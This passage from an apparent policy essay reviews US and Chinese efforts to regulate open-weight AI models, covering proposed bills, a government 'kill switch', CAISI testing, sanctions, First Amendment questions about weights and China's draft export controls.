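The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2024 NTIA, a branch of the Commerce Department, described the benefits of widely available weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting release. Congress has since considered several bills with conflicting aims.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Representative Gabe Evans sponsors, would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in early September that Congress had advanced the bill, though it had not yet become law. The bill treats the maker's nationality as the main danger. A warning might persuade a bank not to use a Chinese model, but it wouldn't deter a criminal. An American model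 with the same abilities would also be just as hard to recall.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, has a better argument for promoting American models. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a government that wants developers to build on safer ones has to make sure they exist. Safer models could then displace the current ones, as Llama 2 displaced the leaked LLaMA files. If ordinary developers switched, fewer products would have hidden faults, but this would do little about people who prefer a model without safeguards.

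After the attack on Hugging Face, House members proposed a "kill switch" law. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. A kill switch could reach the models involved in that attack because they were on OpenAI's servers, but the government would have no way to switch off an open model on somebody's own machine.

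FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions an executive order in which the White House asked for early access to new models so that officials can examine them. The draft bill it describes would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, but the standards CAISI writes would be voluntary. CAISI already tests Chinese open models, though its assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out weeks after anyone could download them. Such tests give defenders useful warnings but don't prevent release. In August, Tech Policy Press published an article that went further, arguing that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, although a ban on the models would be a terrible idea. Washington has little means of imposing that requirement on a Chinese company.

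The administration has instead considered punishing Chinese developers for alleged distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions could lead American hosting sites and cloud services to drop a developer's models, which would affect much of the models' lawful use but almost none of their criminal use.

A law that required American developers to get a licence before publishing weights might also be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The comparison with weights may not hold, because programmers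 write and read source code to communicate ideas, and nobody reads a table of 70 billion numbers. In November, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) were still asking, in *Where the Weight Lies*, whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

### China's control over the supply

China's government is the one best able to slow the supply of strong open models, because most of their developers are under its jurisdiction. In July 2026 its commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. The options went as far as banning public release. Cheung and Wang describe the emerging policy as a three-tier system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive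 models would stay inside China.

In October Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats them as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models and considers what that would mean for countries that want AI they control themselves. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models, without having decided to do so. The draft is compatible with both readings, and its effect would depend largely on how strictly officials applied it.

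If China did restrict release, the restriction would come closer than any American proposal to a barrier in the 2014 paper's sense, because it would apply before the weights were public. But the most sensitive models would still be available to Chinese companies and the Chinese state, and a leak would have the same result as a release. Countries that had built services on Qwen or GLM could keep the versions they had downloaded, but they would have no assurance of getting a better one, or a corrected one if somebody found a serious flaw.
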